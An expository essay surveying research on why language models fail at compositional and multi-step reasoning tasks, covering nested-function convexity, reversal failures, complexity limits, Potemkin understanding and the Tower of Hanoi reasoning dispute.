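All the combinations so far were short or had at most a few dozen steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConvexBench*, nested up to a hundred functions inside one another and asked whether the result was convex, concave or neither. A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and *concave* if it never runs above. In symbols, f is convex if

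f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y)

for all x and y in its domain and every λ between 0 and 1.

A few rules are enough to solve these problems one layer at a time. For example, x² is convex. The exponential function is convex and increasing, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function. Therefore e^(x²) is convex, and −e^(x²) is concave. The solver works outwards from the innermost function and tracks each result's shape and range.

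The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller Qwen3 models on 300 functions at each depth, split evenly among three classes. They scored the answers by F1 averaged over the classes, where 1.0 is perfect. The models scored 1.0 with two nested functions. Scores began to fall at a depth of five, and GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B scored only about 0.2 at a depth of 100.

On very deep expressions, the models hardly ever recognised a convex or concave function but still got most of the "neither" cases right. They were close to always answering "neither", which would score about 0.17. Context length wasn't the reason, since even the deepest expressions averaged only 1,912 tokens, far fewer than these models can read.

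Liu and colleagues found two main problems in the models' reasoning. The models lost track of brackets, for example by reading g(h(x) + k(x)) as g(h(x)) + k(x). They also stopped checking every layer. As the depth increased, their reasoning grew longer at first but then levelled off or became shorter, and they guessed from a few features of the expression.

Both problems had a remedy. When a program broke the expression into a numbered list of small pieces, the stronger models did almost perfectly even at great depth. When the model also judged each piece in a separate call, and saw only the earlier results that the piece depended on, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B all scored 1.0 at a depth of a hundred. This cost up to ten times as much for the stronger models. They clearly knew the rules and could apply each one, but did not keep doing so unaided. (GPT-5 is now several generations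 old, so the depth at which the newest models start to fail may be very different.)

### Letting software divide the task

A model can also learn to divide tasks itself. The software that runs a model as an agent, called a *harness*, controls what the model sees at each step. Most harnesses keep one growing record of everything that has happened. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a different kind, the Recursive Language Model. It keeps a long text outside the prompt, and the model writes code that splits the text into pieces, sends each piece to a new model call and combines the answers.

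Suppose a model must count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place. If it reads the whole list at once, its prompt is much longer than any it was trained on. With the Recursive Language Model, each call classifies only a handful of questions, and a longer list just means more calls.

The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In the longest, it had to find eight items in 2 to 4 million tokens of text after practising with two items in at most 64,000 tokens. Without a harness, the model improved more on the short tasks than on the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. The method also carried over to new subjects that called for a similar procedure, for example from ranking texts by writing style to ranking mathematics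 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on easier, artificial versions of the calls it would face inside the harness. On difficult tasks with long texts, the trained model scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

They explain these results by saying that each call is "locally in-distribution" even when the whole task is new. This explanation is nearly circular, because they count a prompt as in-distribution if the model can reasonably respond to it. They also offer some separate evidence. In one test where the correct answers to the pieces were known, the calls were about as accurate on long tasks as on short ones, and the top-level code for long tasks closely resembled code from successful training runs.

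Some tasks don't benefit from extra model calls. A simpler harness that let the model write code also did well when a short program could do the whole job, such as following links in a graph, but it fell behind when the model had to read and judge every piece.

### Lacking a part, failing to combine, losing track

When a model gets a question that requires several skills wrong, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may lack one of the skills, be unable to combine skills it has, or combine them properly but make a mistake along the way.

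In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, practice at combining skills in one task helped a model with a new task, but only if it already had the basic skills the new task required. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no training in the basics of the game Countdown solved no Countdown problems. A model with only the basics solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. One that had the basics and had practised combining string functions solved 35%, without practising combinations in Countdown. When a model fails at a combined task, testing each skill separately shows whether one is missing.

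If a model can apply individual functions, it can then be tested on very short combinations of them. The version of Yuan and colleagues' model trained only on single functions got about 90% of them right. If it could combine them freely and each step were equally hard, it should have solved about 0.9² = 81% of problems with two functions and 0.9³ = 73% of problems with three. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems. Occasional mistakes can't explain such a large difference after only two or three steps, so the model must have been failing to combine the functions.

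An even more direct test is to give models the parts in the prompt. *Ineq-Comp* builds harder inequalities out of elementary ones and tests whether models that specialise in formal proofs can prove them. The models did poorly even when the prompt contained proofs of the elementary inequalities.

Occasional slips are a plausible explanation for failure when a task has many steps. In the hardest task that He and colleagues used, the model repeatedly splits a list of numbers into halves, summarises the halves and merges the summaries. For a list of 30 numbers, it must apply four simple skills a total of 147 times. A model that gets each application right 99% of the time would finish without a mistake in 0.99¹⁴⁷, or 23%, of cases. At 98%, it would do so in only 5%. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on each skill and close to zero on the whole task, even if it knows exactly how to combine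 the skills.

The same arithmetic can also show that slips alone don't explain a failure. *Local Success Does Not Compose* tested models on Dafny, a programming language in which a checker verifies that each function meets its specification. Models had passed more than 58% of earlier single-function tests. At that rate, if functions succeeded or failed independently, a five-function program would pass about 7% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts would succeed in about 42% of cases. On chains of functions, the best model succeeded in 2% of cases with eight attempts. One likely reason is that a function can meet its own specification even when that specification guarantees too little for the next function to rely on.

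These proof and program tests used models that newer ones have overtaken, as Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests.

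## Why do models miss cases that follow from what they know?

Occasional slips can explain why a model fails a task with 147 steps, but not why GPT-4 correctly stated which way each direction on a turned compass pointed and then put nearly every object in the wrong place. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such failures, and more than one may apply to the same error. One can often tell the explanations apart because they predict different patterns of error and remedies.

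### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a network has to learn to multiply two numbers, x and y, each of which is either 1 or −1. The training data never contains the case where both are −1.

| x | y | xy | x + y − 1 | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | No |

The rules xy and x + y − 1 both fit the three training cases with zero error, so more training on those cases can't favour either rule. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases.

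Abbe, Bengio and colleagues ran this experiment in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), using strings of 15 numbers in which only the first two affected the answer. A small transformer learned a function very close to x + y − 1.

Abbe and colleagues explain this by the *degree* of the two rules. Any function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one term. For example, xy has degree 2 and x + y − 1 has degree 1. They found that several types of network tend to learn the function that fits the data with the least weight on high-degree terms. They proved this for some very simple networks and observed it in transformers, but the tendency was weaker in other networks.

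This *minimum-degree bias* can produce strange results. Imagine three voters who vote yes (1) or no (−1), and training data in which the first two never both vote no. The majority decision is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2,

which has degree 3. The following function has degree 2 and gives the same result for every vote in the training data:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

If the first two voters now vote no and the third votes yes, the second formula gives (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 1. A network that has learned that formula would classify the motion as carried, even though it received one yes vote and two no votes.

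Abbe and colleagues use the same bias to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. In the multiplication example, the network was trained on strings with at most one −1 and gave wrong answers when there were two. The doubling rule for `twice` likewise fails only on the longer expressions, which are probably far rarer in training data.

### Biases that help

A network's biases can also lead it to the right rule, as they often did in the experiment by Reizinger and colleagues with strings like aabb. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended this test to six artificial languages and five types of network. One type was the LSTM, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

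In each language, the opening broke one rule but left the network able to follow another. These are the percentages of strings in which the network followed the other rule:

| Language | Rule the network could still follow | Random symbols | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then b's | Equal numbers of each | 15.4% | 37.6% | 65.7% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal numbers of each | 0.3% | 6.8% | 18.7% |
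| Two kinds of nested brackets | Square brackets pair up and nest | 12.7% | 54.3% | 98.0% |
| b's, then a's | An even number of a's | 50.0% | 100.0% | 6.7% |

The transformer did best on the first three languages and worst on the last. There it followed the rule in only 15.8% of strings with ordinary openings, so its 6.7% is poor evidence about the effect of unusual ones. Its average error on ordinary text was nearly the same as the LSTM's (0.039 against 0.037), so this error is a poor guide to whether a network has learned the rule. The accuracies also somewhat overstate performance, because Mészáros and colleagues report the highest values.

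While learning the first language, the transformer began to put a's before b's, and only later began to match their numbers. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that networks learn simpler rules first, where a rule is simpler if a shorter computer program can generate it. They describe an ideal predictor that gives each possible explanation a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. Nobody can compute this predictor exactly, but it offers a standard for how a sensible learner would complete an impossible opening.

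"Simple" can mean different things, though. Most people would probably find xy simpler than x + y − 1, but xy has a higher degree. We therefore can't predict much from a general preference for simplicity until we know which measure the network's training favours.

The more varied the training data, the fewer wrong rules fit it. In 2023, *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* reported that transformers could learn new functions from examples in the prompt if the functions belonged to families they had trained on, but failed in various ways on other functions. Today's large models train on far more varied data, which may be one reason the best of them can write programs in a language as obscure as Lamb.

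If a model has learned the wrong rule, its errors should follow that rule consistently. More thinking time may not help, because each step may apply the same wrong rule. A few training examples of the missing kind should help a great deal. In the multiplication example, one such case is enough to rule out x + y − 1.

### When the usual answer is the best bet

A model may also know the right rule but give a wrong answer because that answer is so common. In statistics, a *prior* is the probability one gives something before seeing the evidence, and a strong prior can outweigh weak evidence.

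The cowboy riddle depends on a horse called Friday. In an altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday and there is no trick. A system that predicts text has to allow for the possibility that whoever wrote the altered version meant to tell the riddle and got the day wrong.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 copies of the riddle for every plain question about a cowboy who leaves on Monday, and that one copy in 100 says "Monday" by mistake. For each plain question there are then

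1,000 × 1/100 = 10

misquoted riddles. When a text says "Monday", the chance that it is a misquoted riddle is therefore 10/11, or 91%. If there were only ten copies of the riddle for each plain question, there would be 0.1 misquoted riddles per plain question, and the chance would be 0.1/1.1, or 9%. The evidence in the prompt is the same in both cases, but the best guess about what the writer meant is different.

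These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't have to do this calculation. But pretraining rewards predictions that match the frequencies in the data. In the first case, the answer about the horse would be a good prediction of how the text continues on the web, even though it is a bad answer for a user who wants to know about the cowboy in the question.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from tasks that are about equally hard but not equally common. GPT-4 could decode the common cipher shifts but not the ones next to them, and it was better at adding in base 16 than in base 11. The riddles are the strongest example, because the better a model had memorised the original, the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the altered riddles were simply hard, knowing the original well shouldn't have made them harder.

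On this account, most wrong answers should be ones that would be right for the usual version of the task, and they should become more frequent as that version becomes more common. Stronger evidence in the prompt should also help, as worked sums did when GPT-4 added in base 9. The effect needn't be permanent, since GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet even though it must have seen the normal one far more often.

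### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*. A model that has learned that Daphne Barrington (an invented person) directed *A Journey Through Time* may be unable to name the film's director. The answer follows from what the model learned, but her name came before the film's title in the training text, and in the question the title comes first.

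Some statements don't imply their reverse. For example, "Ann is a teacher" doesn't imply that any given teacher is Ann. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore limits the term "reversal curse" to cases where the reversed statement follows from the original, as "B is the child of A" follows from "A is the parent of B".

The problem persisted in tests published in April 2026. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts. Most of the facts appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn that such facts were reversible. They then asked the models to reverse facts that had appeared in only one direction. Models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, got almost none right.

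Two other kinds of training worked better. One hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides. The other keeps next-token prediction but first shows the model a copy of the sentence with some words hidden. If the copy hides the director's name but leaves the film's title visible, the model can use the title to predict the name.

| Invented facts about | Next token | Next token, with a partly hidden copy | Filling gaps |
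|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

In both methods, the model had to practise predicting the first name from the second. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first name, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0%. The models that could reverse facts had apparently learned each one twice, once in each direction. Their internal activity for a fact was far from their activity for its reverse, and a statistical test found no consistent linear link between the two. The test could not detect more complicated links, so one may exist.

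A small model can fail in this way even if it has learned the relation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained models from scratch on statements about invented families. After enough examples, the models could complete a statement about the son when given a statement that one person was another's father. They got more than 95% of these right with names that had never appeared in training, so they had clearly learned how "father" and "son" are related. Even models with two or three layers did fairly well.

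The same kind of model did much worse when a question about a stored fact reversed the order of the names. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to predicting words from left to right. Models that fill in hidden words in any order didn't have this problem, and training on both orders reduced it.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, note that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" but fail after "The capital of X:". They trained one model on facts in five forms and another on the same facts as plain statements only. Both models then learned new facts from identical plain statements and could complete those statements about equally well. Only the first model, which had already learned how to respond to the other forms, did well when tested on the new facts in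 those forms.

If storage is the problem, putting the fact into the prompt should make the question easy. Storage therefore can't explain errors on `twice` when the prompt contains the definition. The models in these studies are also small, and the largest that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested has 4 billion weights. Leading models are probably trained on well-known facts in many orders and wordings, so the storage problem should mainly affect obscure facts.

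### What one pass through the network can do

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer. If a problem requires more sequential steps than the layers can perform, a single pass can't complete them all.

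Complexity theorists have stated this limit more exactly. Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The circuits may include gates that output whether most of their inputs are on.

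Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, tested models on a problem that probably lies outside this class. The prompt contains a grammar, and the model has to decide whether the grammar can produce a certain string. Here is a very small grammar:

```
S → X Y      X → P Q
P → k        Q → m        Y → n
```

S becomes X Y, and X becomes P Q, so the grammar produces `k m n`. It can't produce `m k n`, because no rule puts Q before P. A larger grammar may have several rules for each letter, and the model then has to search through many ways of building the string.

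Writing out steps removes the fixed limit, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. A result from the last layer can go back in at the first, so the number of steps in a row can grow with the length of the answer. In theory, a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve every problem of this kind. But Petty and colleagues calculate that the steps needed grow at least in proportion to

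G × ℓ^1.7,

where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, this comes to about 390,000, ignoring constant factors.

The models in the test, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, fell far short of this. They mostly did well on small grammars and short strings but dropped to near chance on the larger grammars. Past a certain problem size, their reasoning became shorter and they switched from a proper method to guesswork, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". Writing out steps made a solution possible, but the models didn't write enough of them.

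The tests took place in spring 2025, and models can now work for far longer, as Anthropic's did on 3-SAT. A coding agent could also write a short program to check the string using standard textbook methods.

A chain of thought doesn't supply missing facts, and it gives the model more chances to make mistakes. It also isn't always necessary. Calculating `twice(twice)(twice)(twice)(add3)(10)` by repeated addition takes 65,536 steps, but someone who knows the law of powers can find the answer with a few multiplications.

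If models fail because they do too little computation, their errors should depend on how many sequential steps a question needs and hardly at all on how rare the question is. A familiar chain of `add3` calls should be as hard as a nested `twice` with the same number of steps, and writing out the steps should help with both. The results on the birth-year questions only partly fit this prediction. Models did better when they could write down the author first, but a two-step question is hardly too deep for a large network.

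### A rule that the right cue brings out

Sometimes a model knows a rule and has enough computing power to apply it, but doesn't. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 got better at adding in base 7 when researchers forced them to begin their responses with a word like "Okay". The word contained no information about arithmetic, so it must have triggered a way of working that the models had already learned.

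Jang and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing the model's internal activity just before it answered. This could make the model produce a fact it had otherwise failed to retrieve, or stop it from producing one it knew. The same change worked for other facts and even for other relations, such as currencies instead of capitals, so it must have affected whether the model used what it had stored, rather than supplying the answer.

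A model may also lack information about what the user wants. GPT-5 failed to beat a simple predictor on sequences of marks from a hidden machine, but matched an exhaustive search once the prompt explained where the marks came from. A cue like "Okay" would not have given it that information. So when a change to the prompt fixes a failure, it is worth checking whether the new prompt added information about the task or only triggered a better method.

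This explanation can easily be stretched to fit almost any failure, because almost any failure will disappear if the prompt contains enough help, including the answer. To test it fairly, researchers should decide in advance what the extra text may contain and rule out worked solutions. They should also give the same text to a model that is known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the text taught the skill and didn't merely help the original model use a skill it already had.

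This partly overlaps with the effect of common answers. If most questions that look like 6 + 3 can be answered instantly, a model will tend to answer instantly in base 7 too. In that case, the prior favours a way of working rather than a particular answer.

### Copying a pattern onto new symbols

Some parts of a network do work on things they have never met before. The best understood are *induction heads*, which continue a repeated pattern. An attention head is a part of a layer that passes information from one position in the text to another. Consider this sequence:

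`§ ¶ @ % §`

The natural continuation is `¶`, because `¶` followed `§` the first time. Two heads in different layers can find it:

1. At each position, a head in an earlier layer records which symbol came just before. At `¶`, it records `§`.
2. At the final `§`, a head in a later layer searches for a position with the record `§`. It finds `¶`.
3. The later head copies `¶` forward, which makes it the most likely next symbol.

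The later head is the induction head. The method doesn't depend on what the symbols mean or whether they have ever occurred together. It needs at least two layers because the later head uses what the earlier one recorded.

When researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with repeated patterns, it first learned which symbols were common. This helped a little with sequences like those in training, but not with sequences that had longer patterns and a different mix of symbols. The network then suddenly began to copy patterns and made fewer errors on both kinds of sequence. At the same moment, the format of the first layer's output came to match the format the second layer could read.

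Large language models also have induction heads. A model should complete "Then, &^ and #$ had a long argument. Afterwards &^ said to" with "#$". Researchers removed the induction heads one by one from models with up to 70 billion weights. Accuracy fell considerably on prompts like this one but not when ordinary names replaced the symbols, apparently because the models could then rely on what they had memorised. So a model can answer a common question from memory but use a general procedure to answer an unusual version of it.

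A model can lower its training error by memorising the examples or by learning a general procedure. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites research by Saxe and Sodhani on networks that can solve a problem in several ways. These networks tend to adopt the solution they learn fastest. A copying rule helps with every sequence that repeats something, so nearly every example strengthens it, while a memorised sequence helps only when that sequence recurs. If this explanation is right, models should be most likely to learn a general procedure when it helps with many different examples.

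### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

Real data contains exceptions as well as rules, and a model has to learn both. The past tense of "jump" is "jumped", but the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, *Physical Review X*, November 2026) works out mathematically when a network can learn both the rules and the exceptions.

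Each training input in their model is a long list of random numbers, x, with a label of 1 or −1. A hidden rule gives most of the labels:

label = sign(w · x),

where w is a fixed list of weights that the learner doesn't know. For a fraction ε of the inputs, a coin toss decides the label instead. These are the "facts", which the learner can only memorise. It isn't told which labels are facts, and must both recall them and apply the rule to new inputs.

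A simple linear model can't do both well. If it learned the rule perfectly, its answers would match the coin tosses only half the time. Larger models can use different parts of their capacity for the two jobs. Farné and colleagues studied the equivalent of an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns. Two numbers describe how it responds to inputs. One, μ₁, is the strength of the linear part, which picks up the rule. The other, μ⋆, is the strength of the remaining part, which can store exceptions. With a standard measure of error, the best balance is

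μ₁ / μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The best ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are facts and about 0.44 when half are. With more exceptions to store, more of the network's response should go to memory. At the best ratio, the network recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any network of this type can.

Memorising facts does make the network worse at new cases. When facts make up 10% of the training examples and there are about 2.2 examples for each number in the input, the best such network gets 20.8% of new cases wrong, only slightly more than the theoretical minimum of 20.1%. But the difference grows with more data. To halve its error, the network eventually needs four times as many examples, while an ideal learner that didn't have to store the facts would need only twice as many.

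Farné and colleagues also trained image networks on 6,144 pictures, in which cats and dogs had consistent labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. A four-layer network still gave every car its memorised label at the setting where it was best at telling new cats from new dogs. A two-layer network forgot some of the car labels. The researchers don't attribute this difference to depth alone, and they didn't test language models.

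Their results show that a network can learn a rule while it is still memorising. They are weaker evidence about rare kinds of case, since the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Each input also contains so many random numbers that a new input is very unlikely to resemble any particular memorised fact. An altered riddle, by contrast, differs from a memorised one by a few words. That may be why memory does much more harm with altered riddles than in the mathematical model.

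### Which explanation fits which failure?

No single explanation covers all the failures. These matches seem the most plausible:

| Failure | Most likely explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks misjudge inputs missing from training | The data fits more than one rule | The answers follow another rule that fits |
| Models miss altered riddles and rare cipher shifts | The usual version is too common | Errors follow frequency more than difficulty |
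| Models can't recall a fact in reverse | The model stored it in one direction | Training on the reverse direction helps |
| Models answer two-step questions wrongly at once | Partly the limits of a single pass | Writing down the middle step helps |
| Models guess on large grammars or a hundred nested functions | The model stops using a method it has | It uses the method on small cases |
| Models can't predict marks from a hidden machine | The prompt lacks context | An explanation of the source helps |

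The matches are best supported where researchers intervened, for example by changing the training data or the model's internal activity. The cipher and riddle results come mostly from comparisons, so something other than frequency may contribute to them.

Finding the cause of a single wrong answer requires trying the remedies. Suppose a model says that `twice(twice)(twice)(add3)(0)` is 24, when the definition in the prompt gives 48. Storage can't be the cause, because the model doesn't have to recall anything. If the model answered at once, the next step is to have it try again and write out each substitution. If it then gets 48, it could apply the definition but either had too little room to do so or didn't start applying it. A prompt that asks for care but still allows only a short answer can help to tell these two causes apart.

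If the model writes out its steps and still answers 24, the steps should show where it went wrong. It may have made a single slip, which would probably not recur in ten more attempts. If it doubles the number of additions for every `twice` on each attempt, it has probably learned a rule that works for the short expressions and is using it instead of the definition. Renaming `twice` to something meaningless would then test whether the familiar name triggers that rule. If the errors disappear, it does, and the model could follow the definition all along.

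## Do these failures show a lack of understanding?

A model that defines `twice` correctly and then answers 24 instead of 48 seems not to understand its own definition. Many people draw this conclusion from failures of the kind described so far. Written out as premises, their argument is:

1. Whoever understands a concept applies it correctly to the cases it plainly settles.
2. Language models get some of those cases wrong.
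3. Therefore, language models don't understand those concepts.

The word "plainly" excludes cases that follow from a definition but take enormous effort to work out, such as breaking a cipher. The conclusion also applies only to the concepts a model fails with, so a model that misapplies `twice` may still understand addition.

### Does understanding guarantee right answers?

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They used the term *systematicity* to mean that whoever can handle some combinations of known parts can also handle the related combinations. They explained this by proposing that the mind builds thoughts from parts, using rules that work for any part of the right type.

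The neural networks of the time had no such rules built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be trained to handle both sentences, but argued that it could just as well be trained to handle only one. Nothing about networks in general therefore explained why human thought is always systematic.

Later experiments support both points. Lake and Baroni's early networks failed on "jump twice", while their 2023 network combined words about as well as people did. Researchers therefore have to test how systematic a particular language model is. But even a fully systematic thinker can make mistakes, so systematicity doesn't show that understanding guarantees right answers.

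Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a more direct argument, which starts from how exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few consistent ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

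The researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*,

and no smaller part of S would do. For many concepts, a correct definition is usually enough to convince us that a person has understood. But the guarantee only covers human interpretations. A model might answer every keystone question correctly and still misuse the concept, which the researchers call *Potemkin understanding*, after the legend of fake villages with nothing behind their façades.

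They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then looked at how often a model that had given a correct definition failed to use the concept:

| Task | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
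| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 |

The first rate is scaled so that guessing scores 1, which means about 28% of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

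Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept, and then to classify it in a separate conversation. A score of 0 meant that a model's two answers were always consistent, and 1 meant that they were consistent no more often than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 also had the joint highest error rate on the editing task, at 52%, so a consistent model can still often be wrong.

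In a further test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. The researchers treat the rate of disagreement as a lower limit on Potemkin understanding, since a model may fail to notice some of its mistakes. But the two tests of self-agreement rank the models very differently, so they are very unlikely to both measure how coherent a model's concepts are. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most consistent models in the first test (0.09) and the worst in the second (0.86), while GPT-4o was the worst in the first and among the better ones in the second (0.46).

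The essay *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, but its author wishes someone had given people the same tasks. The author guesses that people who can define a concept wouldn't misuse it 20% to 30% of the time. (The essay halves all three error rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled rates only where guessing would be right half the time.) The researchers rely on examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make.

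Some of the tasks also weren't clear-cut. For the psychology concepts, behavioural scientists labelled 40 responses from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. People can disagree about whether a response shows a particular bias, but the rules of a game determine whether a strategy is dominant, so errors in game theory are better evidence for the argument.

The formal definition is too strict as well. A single wrong answer makes f different from f*, so by this definition anyone who has ever misjudged a haiku does not understand what a haiku is. The definition also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, although the same model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. It would be more realistic to ask how likely a model is to be right on each kind of case.

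People get plain cases wrong too. In the riddle experiment, adults missed about a fifth of the altered riddles, which contained no trick. Nobody would conclude from this that they don't know which day comes three days after Friday. If people can understand a concept and still make occasional mistakes, anyone arguing that models lack understanding has to show that models make too many mistakes, or make them in conditions where a person who understood would not.

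Understanding may also come in degrees. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) uses coloured-grid puzzles with ten tasks for each concept and three test grids for each task, so a solver can get from 0 to 30 grids right for a concept such as counting. A yes-or-no verdict on a solver that gets 24 right would discard most of that information.

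### When a wrong answer has another cause

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between *competence*, what speakers know about their language, and *performance*, what they do with it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar. Similarly, a model's wrong answer counts against its understanding only if a lack of competence caused it.

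A dispute in 2025 showed how hard this can be to establish. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. There is a simple method:

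1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to its destination.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 are each the same problem with one fewer disk, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one more. A puzzle with n disks therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The models solved small puzzles but almost never solved ones above a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, their scores began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

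Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

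Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. When someone else tried to repeat the experiment, a model stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, and its output gave avoiding an overly long answer as the reason. Lawsen therefore asked four models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. They were right nearly every time, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure.

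The objection about length is weaker than it seems. At about ten tokens per move, the 255-move solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and even a solution for 12 disks would fit within the 64,000 tokens that most of the models could write. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Saving space would not by itself explain these errors.

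Occasional slips, which add up over a long task, are a better explanation, at least in part. These are the chances for a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether slips were to blame by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when its choices were partly random. But a model can slip even without randomness, so the result doesn't rule out slips as the cause.

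Other figures from the same experiment show that slips at a constant rate can't fully explain the failures. If the first error comes at around move 40, the model is getting roughly one move in 40 wrong. At that rate it would solve fewer than half of the puzzles with five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The models must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew, although the rules stayed the same.

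Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request, so it no longer had to produce one long answer. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

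The results for the river puzzle were very different. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably got a hundred pairs across in a boat that holds four people. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

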